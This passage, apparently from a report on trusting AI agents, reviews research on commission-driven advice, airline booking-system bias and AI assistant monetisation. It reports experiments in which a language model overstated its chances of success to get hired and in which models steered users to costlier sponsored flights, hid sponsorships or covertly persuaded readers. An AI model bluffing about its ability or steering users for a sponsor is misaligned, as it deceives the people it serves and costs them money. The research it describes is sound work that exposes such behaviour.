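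Arghal and colleagues prove that, in their two-task game, the prospect of more work can't make strategic agents fully honest. Suppose that every agent reported truthfully and the user knew it. She would take a high report as proof that the task was easy, and because 15% of easy tasks fail anyway, she would blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee, and keep its reputation for honesty when it failed. Admitting that the task was hard would lose it the fee and make it look less able. It would therefore lie, which contradicts the assumption that every agent reports truthfully.

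How much a strategic agent bluffs on the first task depends on what it would lose by failing. If the user would hire it again even after a failure, as with an agent that has an excellent reputation, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end the relationship, it still bluffs on every hard task if the current fee matters to it more than 0.85 times as much as the next one. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. In the nine combinations of beliefs that the researchers examined for this case, the rate ranged from 14% to 93% of hard tasks. Making such an agent even more patient would not lower the rate.

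### What a language model did with the same incentive

Arghal and colleagues then put OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model in the agent's position. They explained the rules, told it that it was a strategic agent of high ability, and gave it its true chance of success on each task, so it couldn't overstate its chances by accident. In about 4,000 trials, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks, so it almost never understated its chances.

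In situations where the theory predicts that a perfect strategist would bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72%. Judging by the payoffs it stated, it seems to have underestimated how readily the user would hire it and how well its reputation would survive a failure.

Arghal and colleagues calculated how much a user would lose by taking the reports at face value. They measured the gains from delegation as the difference between having an honest agent and having none. On average, the model's bluffing eliminated 68% of those gains. A user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed could recover some of the loss by being more selective. But 71% of the loss came from information missing from the reports, and the user couldn't recover it because she still couldn't tell which high reports were bluffs.

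If every agent were strategic, a user who believed them would be better off with no agent unless more than 64% of them were able. Even if all of them were able, she would lose 36% of what honest agents would have given her. If more than 73% were able, though, she would do better than a wary user who knew how agents bluff but underestimated how many were able. The wary user would turn away too many agents worth hiring.

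The exact percentages deserve little weight. The paper is a preprint that tests one model, and the researchers wrote the incentive to bluff into the prompt. Changing the wording raised the bluffing rate to as much as 86% and the user's loss to as much as 85%. The game lasts only two tasks, and the researchers assumed, rather than measured, the model's behaviour on the second. The calculations also replace the user with a formula that assumes people update their beliefs perfectly.

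The model assumes that the user never fails when she works alone, which is its most important limitation for a user whose agent outperforms her. If the traveller got only 80% of her own bookings right, the threshold would drop from 60% to 40%. She should then hire the agent she refused above, whose high report implied a 56% chance of success, even though she would be just as justified in distrusting its claims.

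In another test, the researchers did not tell the model its chances. They asked it the same multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once on their own and once as part of the game. Outside the game, the model stated an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. In the game, its confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%, and the researchers could not identify why. When it stated at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time in it.

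### How well stated confidence matches results

The model was overconfident even on the plain questions, where it had nothing to gain. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites a growing body of work finding that language models are often systematically overconfident. It adds that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for the results it gets, can worsen calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. A well-calibrated agent that states 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time.

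A small model's stated confidence can be almost meaningless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A measure based on the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words is substantially better at separating right answers from wrong ones. So the model contains some information about its own accuracy that the user doesn't get from its stated confidence.

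Users may be partly responsible for agents' overconfidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier research that links overconfident answers to training on human preferences, because people prefer answers that sound certain. An agent can therefore overstate its ability without anyone intending to deceive users.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prompting alone does not consistently remove an agent's overconfidence, and that calibration depends on how the prompt is worded. Training looks more promising. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for stating a confidence that matches whether it eventually completes the task. The training made the agent's previously unreliable stated confidence a useful early warning of failure, without reducing its success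 rate. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. The successful tests used fairly small models in two text-based game worlds. In a simulated online shop, which is closer to what a booking agent does, the agent succeeded too rarely to show whether the method worked.

People respond to stated confidence even when it is a poor guide. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that users' confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's, and that this could persist after the AI was gone. Telling people immediately whether each decision was correct reduced the effect.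 *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

With enough feedback, most people can learn to discount an overconfident AI. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's answers to a visual puzzle along with its confidence, and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. The puzzle gave no clue, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant. When the AI was overconfident, participants judged 55% of its answers correctly in the first ten of 50 rounds and 87% in the last ten. Learning was harder when high confidence signalled a wrong answer, and 44% of participants in that condition failed to learn the pattern.

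These conditions were close to ideal for learning. Participants always found out whether the AI was right, even when they had judged that it was wrong, and its bias never changed. The traveller finds out how well the agent does only on the trips she delegates, and a strategic agent can bluff more once she trusts it.

### When a claim of ability becomes believable

Dealing with the same agent repeatedly helps if the user can see failures and the agent values her future business, but a single user learns slowly. In the Confidence Game, an able strategic agent that always claims an 85% chance of success succeeds 71% of the time. Suppose the traveller drops any agent that fails at least four times in ten bookings. This rule would wrongly drop an agent with a true 85% success rate only 5% of the time, but it would drop the strategic agent only about a third of the time. If she makes five bookings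 a year, the test would take two years. She may also be tempted to drop the agent after a single error, which at these rates would tell her little about its honesty.

An independent tester can do much better. Over 1,000 tasks, the tester would expect about 150 failures from the agent whose claim is true and 290 from the bluffer, too large a difference to be luck. *Blind Spots* (2026) uses a suitable method for tasks that models perform by typing commands into a computer. It asks each model for its chance of success before a task, averages five estimates, and compares the average with the model's success rate over repeated attempts. A user who knew how far a model's estimates were from its success rate could correct for the difference.

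Test records have a further advantage over claims, which is that a missing record can suggest a bad score. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. If developers can prove their agents' scores, the one with the best score has a reason to publish it. The one with the next-best score then has a reason to publish too, so that users don't confuse its agent with worse ones, and so on. Users can then infer a bad score from silence, but only if they know that the developer could have published a score and notice that it didn't.

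Even a genuine track record can mislead if the test leaves out the incentives the agent faces in use. gpt-oss-120b was overconfident by about 10 percentage points when asked plain mathematics questions, but by about 19 points in a game where high confidence could get it hired. A useful test would therefore have to include such incentives.

Penalties discourage bluffing by making it expensive. Kartik's model falls between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure because the sender can lie, but lying has a cost. The agent described earlier charges $10 and gets hired whenever it claims high confidence. Refunding the fee after a failure isn't quite enough to make it honest, because it keeps the $10 in the 15% of hard tasks where it succeeds, so a bluff still earns it $1.50 on average. If it must instead pay more than about $12 for each failure, bluffing on hard tasks loses money. Above about $67,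 it would lose money even on easy tasks and would turn down work it does well. A payment between those amounts makes honesty the most profitable policy, even for an agent that seeks only to maximize its earnings and will never deal with the user again.

Training an agent against outcomes can make its stated confidence more accurate because the developer sees every result and can penalise each mismatch. A user can seek a remedy only if a contract or the law allows it, and only for failures she notices. She would notice a wrong date, but rarely that the agent had missed a cheaper fare.

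## Commission-funded advisers and booking systems

A commission is a payment from a seller to an intermediary for each sale the intermediary brings about. Insurance agents, mortgage brokers and travel agents have relied on commissions for generations, and many hotel-booking sites now do too. The hotel pays the site a share of the traveller's bill, and the traveller pays the site nothing directly. She may reasonably worry about steering, where an intermediary directs her towards an option because it pays the intermediary more.

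Most of the evidence on steering concerns human advisers, but airlines also built it into software more than forty years ago.

### How a commission changes a recommendation

In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2012) model an adviser who recommends one of two products, A or B, to a client who can't tell which suits her better. The adviser looks into her case and estimates the probability q that A is the better fit. He earns a commission of fA if she buys A and fB if she buys B. Her buying the right product instead of the wrong one is also worth an amount w to him, because he has a conscience or fears a fine or the loss of his licence.

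Recommending A is worth fA + wq to him, and recommending B is worth fB + w(1 − q). He therefore recommends A whenever q is above

1/2 − (fA − fB)/(2w).

If the commissions are equal, he recommends whichever product is more likely to suit her. If w is 100 and A pays 20 more in commission than B, the cutoff falls to 40%. He will then recommend A to a client who has a 45% chance of being suited by it, although B is more likely to suit her.

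Only the difference between the commissions creates the bias. If both sellers pay 200, the adviser is as impartial as if both paid nothing, although the commissions may make both products more expensive. So knowing that an adviser earns large commissions is little help in judging which seller he favors, or whether he favors either.

The harm depends on how large the difference is compared with w. Suppose q is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and A pays 20 more than B:

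| Value the adviser puts on suitability (w) | Cutoff for recommending A | Clients who get the product that suits them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 74% |
| 40 | 25% | 69% |
| 25 | 10% | 59% |
| 20 | 0% | 50% |

An impartial adviser would recommend the better product 75% of the time, since even he is often unsure which one suits the client. The adviser in the first row does almost as well, because he misdirects only clients for whom the two products were nearly equally suitable. The adviser in the last row recommends A to everybody, so his advice is no more accurate than a coin toss.

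### How naive and wary clients fare

A client rarely knows w or the commissions, so a lot depends on what she assumes about them. *Financial Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) compares naive clients, who believe the adviser is impartial, with wary clients, who expect commissions and correctly anticipate how they affect the advice.

Suppose the right product is worth $1,000 to a client and the wrong one is worth nothing. A naive client who hears "buy A" from the adviser with a 10% cutoff thinks A has a 75% chance of suiting her, so she will pay up to $750. But the adviser says this to nine clients out of ten, and A suits only 55% of them. A client who pays $750 therefore loses $200 on average.

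A wary client will pay no more than $550, so she doesn't lose money this way. But she has to discount good advice as heavily as bad. Suppose the adviser is 95% sure that A suits her. He would say the same thing to a client with a 15% chance, and she can't tell which client she is. If the seller can't profitably offer A for less than $600, she turns down something worth $950 to her and forgoes a $350 gain at that price, even though she reasoned correctly from what she knew. Only a recommendation of B would convince her, because it goes against the adviser's commission, and B suits 95% of the clients who hear it.

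Naive clients also help explain why advice so often seems free. Suppose option B is to buy nothing and the true cutoff is 40%. A naive client expects the adviser to tell her to buy half the time. If he cuts his upfront fee by $10 and the seller raises the price of A by $20, she expects to pay the same on average. But he will tell 60% of clients to buy, so they pay an average of $12 more to save $10. The adviser and the seller can keep doing this until the fee reaches zero. The higher price also makes each sale more profitable, which gives the seller reason to pay a higher commission and bias the advice further. Competition doesn't stop this, because a rival who charges openly for impartial advice looks worse to a client who thinks she already gets it free.

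Naivety seems to be common. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey by Chater, Inderst and Huck of about 6,000 Europeans who had recently bought investments. More than half thought advisers, or the staff of a company selling its own products, gave completely independent advice or information. Only a minority believed or knew that the intermediary had received a commission or bonus for the sale.

There is a case for commissions when clients are wary. In *How (not) to pay for advice*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2012) argue that payments conditional on a sale can motivate an adviser to find out which specialised product a client needs. Commissions can also direct business to producers with lower costs, which make more on each sale and can afford to pay advisers more. Neither benefit helps a client who believes the advice is impartial and pays too much for it.

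### What advisers recommended to researchers posing as clients

Clients find it hard to judge the quality of financial advice even after receiving it, so researchers test it by sending people to advisers with prepared cases for which the researchers already know what good advice would be.

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors posing as clients to financial advisers. Some auditors presented portfolios that reflected a mistake profitable for advisers, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others presented portfolios that ran against the advisers' interests, such as a diversified set of low-fee index funds, which track the market. The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the profitable ones. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on clients who arrived with the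 diversified, low-fee portfolio and would have been better off without the advice.

In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) hired and trained people to visit life-insurance agents in India. The visits concerned term insurance, which only covers the risk of death over a set period, and whole life insurance, which combines this cover with savings. The researchers calculated that a term policy plus a savings account could provide more than six times as much value as a whole life policy. Agents earned far more from whole life policies because these had higher premiums and usually a higher commission rate.

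In sixty pilot visits, the shoppers described needs that term insurance would meet, and only 9% of agents gave the right advice. In the main experiment, agents recommended only term insurance to 5% of the shoppers who needed it, and only whole life to 74%. One agent asked a shopper who wanted term insurance whether he was planning to kill himself, and another said that term insurance was not for women. When the study ended, the researchers offered the three remaining auditors money towards a policy of their own, and all three bought term insurance.

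The researchers also varied what the shoppers said. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation if the shopper said he needed affordable cover against risk, and 10 points more likely if he merely said he had heard it was a good product. A mistaken belief influenced the advice almost as much as an actual need, probably because contradicting a customer risks losing the sale. Agents also gave worse advice to shoppers who seemed to know less about insurance.

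Agents gave better recommendations when the shopper said he was also considering buying from another agent. Government ownership of the insurer did not improve the advice, as agents who sold policies from government-owned insurers were 12 percentage points less likely to include term insurance.

These results are probably close to the worst that commissions produce, because the difference in commissions was large, the agents had little to fear from selling an unsuitable policy, and each agent sold the products of a single company. The visits also don't measure a possible benefit of persistent agents, who may get people to insure their families when they would otherwise have put it off forever.

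Europe's figures look somewhat better but are harder to interpret. Anagol and colleagues describe a study for the European Commission, based on 1,200 visits to financial advisers in 27 countries, that rated nearly 60% of the advice unsuitable. The study counted recommendations of shares or mutual funds as unsuitable because they were too risky, but under standard financial theory most people should own some.

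### Advisers who take their own bad advice

Bad financial advice can come from advisers' mistaken beliefs as well as from commissions. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero compared the personal investments of Canadian advisers with those of their clients. Both groups traded often, chased past returns and bought expensive actively managed funds. The advisers kept investing this way after they left the industry, which suggests they weren't doing it just to make their sales pitches more convincing.

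Much of the bad advice in this sample was therefore sincere. A client who asks her adviser where he puts his own money may get a truthful answer and still end up with a poor portfolio. In Mayer and colleagues' terms for trust, such an adviser has enough benevolence but too little ability, and removing his commission would not improve his knowledge of index funds.

Sincere error can't explain all bad advice, though. In July 2010, India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commissions on one type of policy that combined insurance with investments in shares. Anagol and colleagues found that agents then became much less likely to recommend it and recommended whole life insurance instead, which paid higher commissions that they did not have to disclose. The new rule gave agents who honestly believed in the first policy no reason to stop recommending it.

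A client loses money whether her adviser is biased or mistaken, but the remedies differ. If he is biased, she should look for an adviser whose pay doesn't depend on her choice. If he is mistaken, she needs a way to test his advice, and changing how he is paid will do little to help.

### How airlines built bias into reservation systems

American Airlines and IBM developed Sabre around 1960 to track the airline's own seats. In 1976, American began installing Sabre terminals in travel agencies, and United Airlines did the same with a competing system called Apollo. A travel agent typed in a route and a date, and the system listed flights from many airlines, a few to a screen. In a 1982 study by American, agents chose the flight on the first line more than half the time and a flight on the first screen 92% of the time.

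American controlled Sabre's ranking formula. At first it adjusted the weight given to factors such as journey length and departure time in ways that favoured its own flights. When this worked, American became bolder. In late 1981, a small competitor called New York Air added flights between New York and Detroit, an important route for American. New York Air's flights soon appeared at the bottom of the display, its bookings fell sharply, and it cut its Detroit flights from eight a day to none. On 49 routes where American competed with Continental, Sabre left out Continental's discount fares. Airlines could also pay the owner of a system for better treatment in its display.

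Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, told Congress in 1983 that the airline's competitive reason for creating its booking system was to give its own flights preference and thereby gain market share.

The airline that owned the booking system earned the whole profit on a ticket when a travel agent booked its flight, but at most a booking fee when the agent booked a competitor's. In the terms of Inderst and Ottaviani's model, this difference in payment was much larger than most commissions. The airline probably put little value on suitability, because travellers blamed the travel agent for a bad connection, if they blamed anyone.

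A loyal travel agent could still book the wrong flight because he relied on a list that American Airlines had arranged. He had no stake in American's profits, but he could not easily see which flights the airline had moved to the fourth screen. Knowing an agent for twenty years gave a traveller good evidence about him but almost none about his booking software.

In 1984, the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the federal airline regulator, adopted rules against this. Airlines that owned reservation systems had to provide a main display that ranked all flights by the same criteria, without regard to which airline operated them. The rules also prohibited discrimination in the fees the systems charged other airlines.

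The rules dealt with the crudest bias, but criteria that look neutral can still favour some airlines. A formula that penalises connections between two different airlines helps a large airline that can fly passengers the whole way, even though it applies equally to everyone. Airlines also learned to sell a single flight under two airlines' codes, which made it appear more than once and pushed competitors off the first screen. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, revised the rules in 1992 and phased them out in 2004. By then, the American airlines had sold their stakes in the systems.

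Passengers didn't uncover the bias in Sabre because they couldn't see what it had hidden. New York Air and Continental could notice it because their bookings fell, and they had a strong reason to complain to the government. Sellers who lose business to steering may therefore protect users better than users can protect themselves, provided the sellers can see how the system ranks them.

### Whether hotel sites rank by commission

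A modern hotel-booking site earns more from some bookings than from others, even though no airline is behind it. Ranking hotels by commission alone would serve the site badly, because it gets paid only when somebody books. To maximise revenue, it would rank them by commission multiplied by the chance that the user books. Suppose two hotels each charge $200 a night. One pays a 15% commission and has a 12% chance of being booked, while the other pays 18% and has a 10% chance. Each is worth an average of $3.60 to the site, so it would rank them equally, although users are a fifth more likely to book the first. This is a mild bias, comparable to that of the adviser with a high w.

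The available evidence suggests that payment is one of several factors that influence how booking sites rank hotels. Hotels with Booking.com's "preferred partner" status pay a higher commission and become more visible in its results. In 2019, after investigating how Booking.com, Expedia and several other sites presented their results, Britain's competition regulator obtained commitments from them to tell users when the commission a hotel pays has affected its position.

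The best evidence of harm concerns trivago, a site that compares other sites' prices for the same hotel room. Those sites paid trivago for each click. In 2020, Australia's Federal Court found that trivago had misled consumers by presenting its most prominent offer as the best deal, when the ranking gave significant weight to how much the booking site paid. In about two-thirds of the listings the court considered, a cheaper offer was available than the one in the top position, so users who chose the top offer paid more for the same room. The court later imposed a penalty of A$44.7 million.

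Payment can also affect a ranking indirectly. *Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection* (Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger, 2020) found that hotels ranked lower on a booking site when they charged less elsewhere, such as on their own websites. The sites may be punishing hotels that undercut them. Another, more innocent explanation is that the sites rank hotels by expected bookings, which fall when users find the same room cheaper elsewhere and book it there. In either case, the hotels that a traveller would most like to hear about appear lower on the list.

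Position matters less to a careful user than one might infer from the Sabre figures. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used data from Expedia, which had shown some users hotels in random order. A higher position made people more likely to click on a hotel, but did not make them more likely to book once they had clicked. A steered list therefore works mainly by limiting what people look at. A traveller can counter much of this in a few minutes by sorting by price or checking a second site. She loses that protection if she hands the whole search to an agent, because she then sees only the agent's choice.

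### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

Telling clients about an adviser's conflict of interest can make the problem worse, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from another participant who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. Some of the latter had to disclose this conflict.

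Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those who had disclosed it suggested about $24. People discounted the advice more after a disclosure, taking off roughly $6 instead of $3. But the advice was $4 higher, so their estimates were still higher than those of people who knew nothing about the conflict.

Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons. Advisers who have warned a client may feel free to exaggerate because she knows what to expect, and they may also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect her to apply. The first reason amounts to a fall in w. If disclosure reduces w from 100 to 50 and the difference in commissions stays at 20, the cutoff falls from 40% to 30%. A client who learns about the commission and corrects for a cutoff of 40% will then correct too little.

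Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. A traveller booking alone online may therefore find it easier to reject a recommendation with a disclosed commission than a client meeting an adviser in person.

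Disclosure looks better in later experiments. The advisers in the coin experiment could not avoid their conflict of interest, but in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept one. Advisers were more likely to refuse if they would have to disclose it. Inderst and Ottaviani's model predicts something similar for sellers. Raising a disclosed commission makes clients trust the recommendation less and lowers what they will pay for the product, while raising a hidden one leaves the price they pay unchanged. Sellers therefore pay lower commissions if they have to disclose them. The coin experiment could not detect this kind of effect because it fixed the payments in advance.

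The effect of disclosing a commission to clients varies between studies. Inderst and Ottaviani report that Lacko and Pappalardo, in an early experiment, found signs that people overreact to the disclosure and avoid products that would suit them. Chater, Huck and Inderst found that this is less of a problem when client and adviser can talk, which in their laboratory meant typing to each other. Anagol and colleagues cite a high-stakes insurance experiment by De Meza and colleagues in which disclosure did not change what buyers did.

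A disclosure rule also has to cover every product an adviser could recommend. The Indian rule covered only one, and agents moved their customers to another that was at least as profitable for the agents. A booking site that disclosed its commissions on hotels but not on the insurance it offered at checkout would have a similar incentive to steer customers toward the insurance.

### What bans on commissions achieved

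Some governments have gone further and banned commissions. Britain's ban took effect at the end of 2012. Inderst and Ottaviani note that it covers investments such as pensions, annuities and unit trusts but not mortgages or insurance policies. Clients now pay advisers a fee agreed in advance.

The ban seems to have reduced steering. A 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics found that sales had moved away from the products that used to pay the highest commissions. So, at least in Britain, advisers had favoured expensive products partly because they were paid to, and not only out of mistaken belief.

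But fewer people took advice. According to a 2016 review by the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, the share of retail investment products bought without advice rose from about 40% in 2011–12 to about two-thirds in 2014–15. Several large banks stopped advising ordinary customers, and many people with modest savings were unwilling to pay several hundred pounds for advice that had seemed free. Online investment platforms were also growing at the time, so the ban does not explain the whole increase. The figures don't measure how many of the people who went without advice were better off. Those who bought a cheap index fund when they would otherwise have received biased advice gained from the change, but those who left their savings in a current account probably lost.

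Australia banned most commissions on investment advice from July 2013 but let existing arrangements continue. A Royal Commission into the financial industry found in 2019 that some of the largest firms had charged clients continuing fees for advice they never provided. The clients had not noticed, and the firms eventually had to return billions of dollars to them. The practice had started before the ban, but it shows that direct fees have their own problem, because a firm can collect them without doing any work, while an adviser on commission has to arrange a sale before he gets paid. Australia ended most of the remaining commissions on investment advice from 2021.

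## Who pays for AI assistants and whose interests they serve

An AI assistant can earn money from its users, from the sellers whose products it shows them, or from both. OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, according to company figures cited in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026). Only about one user in eighteen pays, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to look for money elsewhere. OpenAI launched advertising in February 2026. The ads appear in the free plan and in a plan that costs $8 a month, according to *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that users could avoid the ads by upgrading to a more expensive plan or by accepting fewer free messages a day.

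### How assistants earn money and what companies promise

Each source of income gives the company a different reason to influence what its assistant recommends:

| Source of income | Who pays | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The user | Keeping her subscribed |
| Advertising | Sellers who want attention | Showing her ads, and keeping her in the conversation |
| Checkout fee | The merchant, when she buys inside the assistant | Getting her to buy, from a merchant that uses the checkout |
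| Commission | The seller, for each sale | Sending her to whoever pays the most |
| Ownership by a retailer | The retailer, out of its sales | Selling her what the retailer stocks |

A company that charges every merchant the same percentage checkout fee on purchases made through its AI assistant earns more when users buy more expensive products. A 2% fee, for example, brings in $10 on a $500 laptop and $18 on a $900 one. Commissions may become common too, since eight in ten merchants in a PYMNTS study expect to pay them on agents' sales.

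It is easiest to tell whose interests an assistant serves when a retailer runs it. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, class Amazon's Rufus and Expedia's Romie as customer support agents that assist businesses. A shopper can treat such an assistant as she would a shop clerk, who may be helpful but is unlikely to recommend a competitor.

It is harder to tell whose interests general assistants serve, so the companies' promises matter more. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would appear separately, with a label. It had made a similar promise in September 2025, when it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods inside a conversation. Merchants paid a small fee on each purchase, and OpenAI said the fee did not influence ChatGPT's product results. But when several merchants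 sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. A merchant that paid the fee could therefore rank above one that didn't, even if OpenAI only wanted to make buying easier.

Anthropic promised in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. A promise about advertising doesn't by itself rule out fees on sales. Microsoft presented its Copilot Checkout to businesses in a January 2026 post on its advertising site, "Conversations that convert", which *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites.

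Advertising can also affect how good the free assistant is. *Monetizing Intelligence* points out that better assistance makes ads more valuable but gives subscribers less reason to pay to avoid them. In its model, some users who see all the ads are better off than they would be if the company sold only subscriptions, while those on the ad-free plan are worse off. So advertising isn't simply a loss to users, provided it stays out of the recommendations.

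### What models do when a company asks them to favour a sponsor

A company can break a promise of independence by adding a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a sentence by asking 23 models, acting as flight-booking assistants, to give priority to certain airlines. They worded the request as a suggestion, so a model could decline it without disobeying an order.

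In the first test, the model had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a preference for particular brands can't explain the result.

In the second test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative. When they did, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and the price 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers.

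The rates for five of the models, averaged over the different versions of each test, show that these two kinds of disloyalty don't go together:

| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when raising a sponsored flight unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

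Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the overpriced flight least often but almost never disclosed a sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast did roughly the reverse. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, but users clearly can't assume that an assistant that recommends well-priced flights will also disclose sponsorships.

The models also differed from the adviser in Inderst and Ottaviani's theory, whose bias grows with his commission. Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. Most models adjusted their recommendations to how much the extra cost would hurt the user, but they responded less consistently to the commission. This fits a model that loosely follows an instruction better than one that calculates the company's profit. A small commission may therefore bias a model about as much as a large one.

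Models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose details suggested a privileged background and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. Even when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the more expensive sponsored one 21% of the time. When the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended its loans 71% of the time.

Telling the models to consider only the customer's interests helped in many cases, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Larger models served users better in the Claude and Gemini families, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, so greater capability may not fix the problem in the next generation.

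None of this shows that any company steers its users this way. The researchers wrote the instruction, and companies have since released newer models. But a mild suggestion was enough here, whereas in the Shell experiment described earlier, Phelps and Ranson used long, emphatic instructions to give the assistant a rival loyalty.

Favouritism doesn't require an advertiser either. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that created them.

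### Whether users notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether AI models could steer people toward sponsored products. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, and randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of five AI models. Depending on the group, the model either listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, or tried to persuade people to choose them.

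| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Share of the books they named as promoted that really were |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

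In the right-hand column, anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero. Only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, and 14.6% did when it hid its intentions. Those who noticed could usually say which books it was promoting.

Chatbots changed people's choices when they tried to persuade, but barely did so when they described the books neutrally. Models praised sponsored books in glowing terms almost every time, but the strongest predictor of success was how often they attached caveats and warnings to the other books. A shopper would find this hard to object to, because she would also expect caveats from a careful adviser, and she would need to notice that the sponsored book didn't get any.

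Users won't be able to tell from the quality of an assistant's other answers that it has been instructed to advertise. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that instructing models to work ads into their replies lowered their performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

How much the steering harmed Salvi and colleagues' participants is less clear. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups, so most people who had wanted their book still wanted it. The researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so these were on average no worse than the others, and all of them cost $10 or less. A reader steered from one decent novel to another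 loses little compared with a traveller steered to a flight at nearly twice the price.

### Mistakes that nobody paid for

An agent can also choose badly when no one has told it to. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They told models to act as a personal shopping assistant, gave no instruction that favoured any seller, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges.

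A product's position still strongly affected how often the models chose it. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it chose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column instead. For both models, moving up from the bottom row was worth about as much to a seller as halving the price. Telling a model to ignore position did not help much.

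Some of the mistakes were very simple. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it about 29% of the time. Newer models generally made fewer of these errors, and all models made fewer when the differences were larger. The harm to the user is therefore usually small. For example, if an agent overlooks a 1% discount, its user pays about 1% more.

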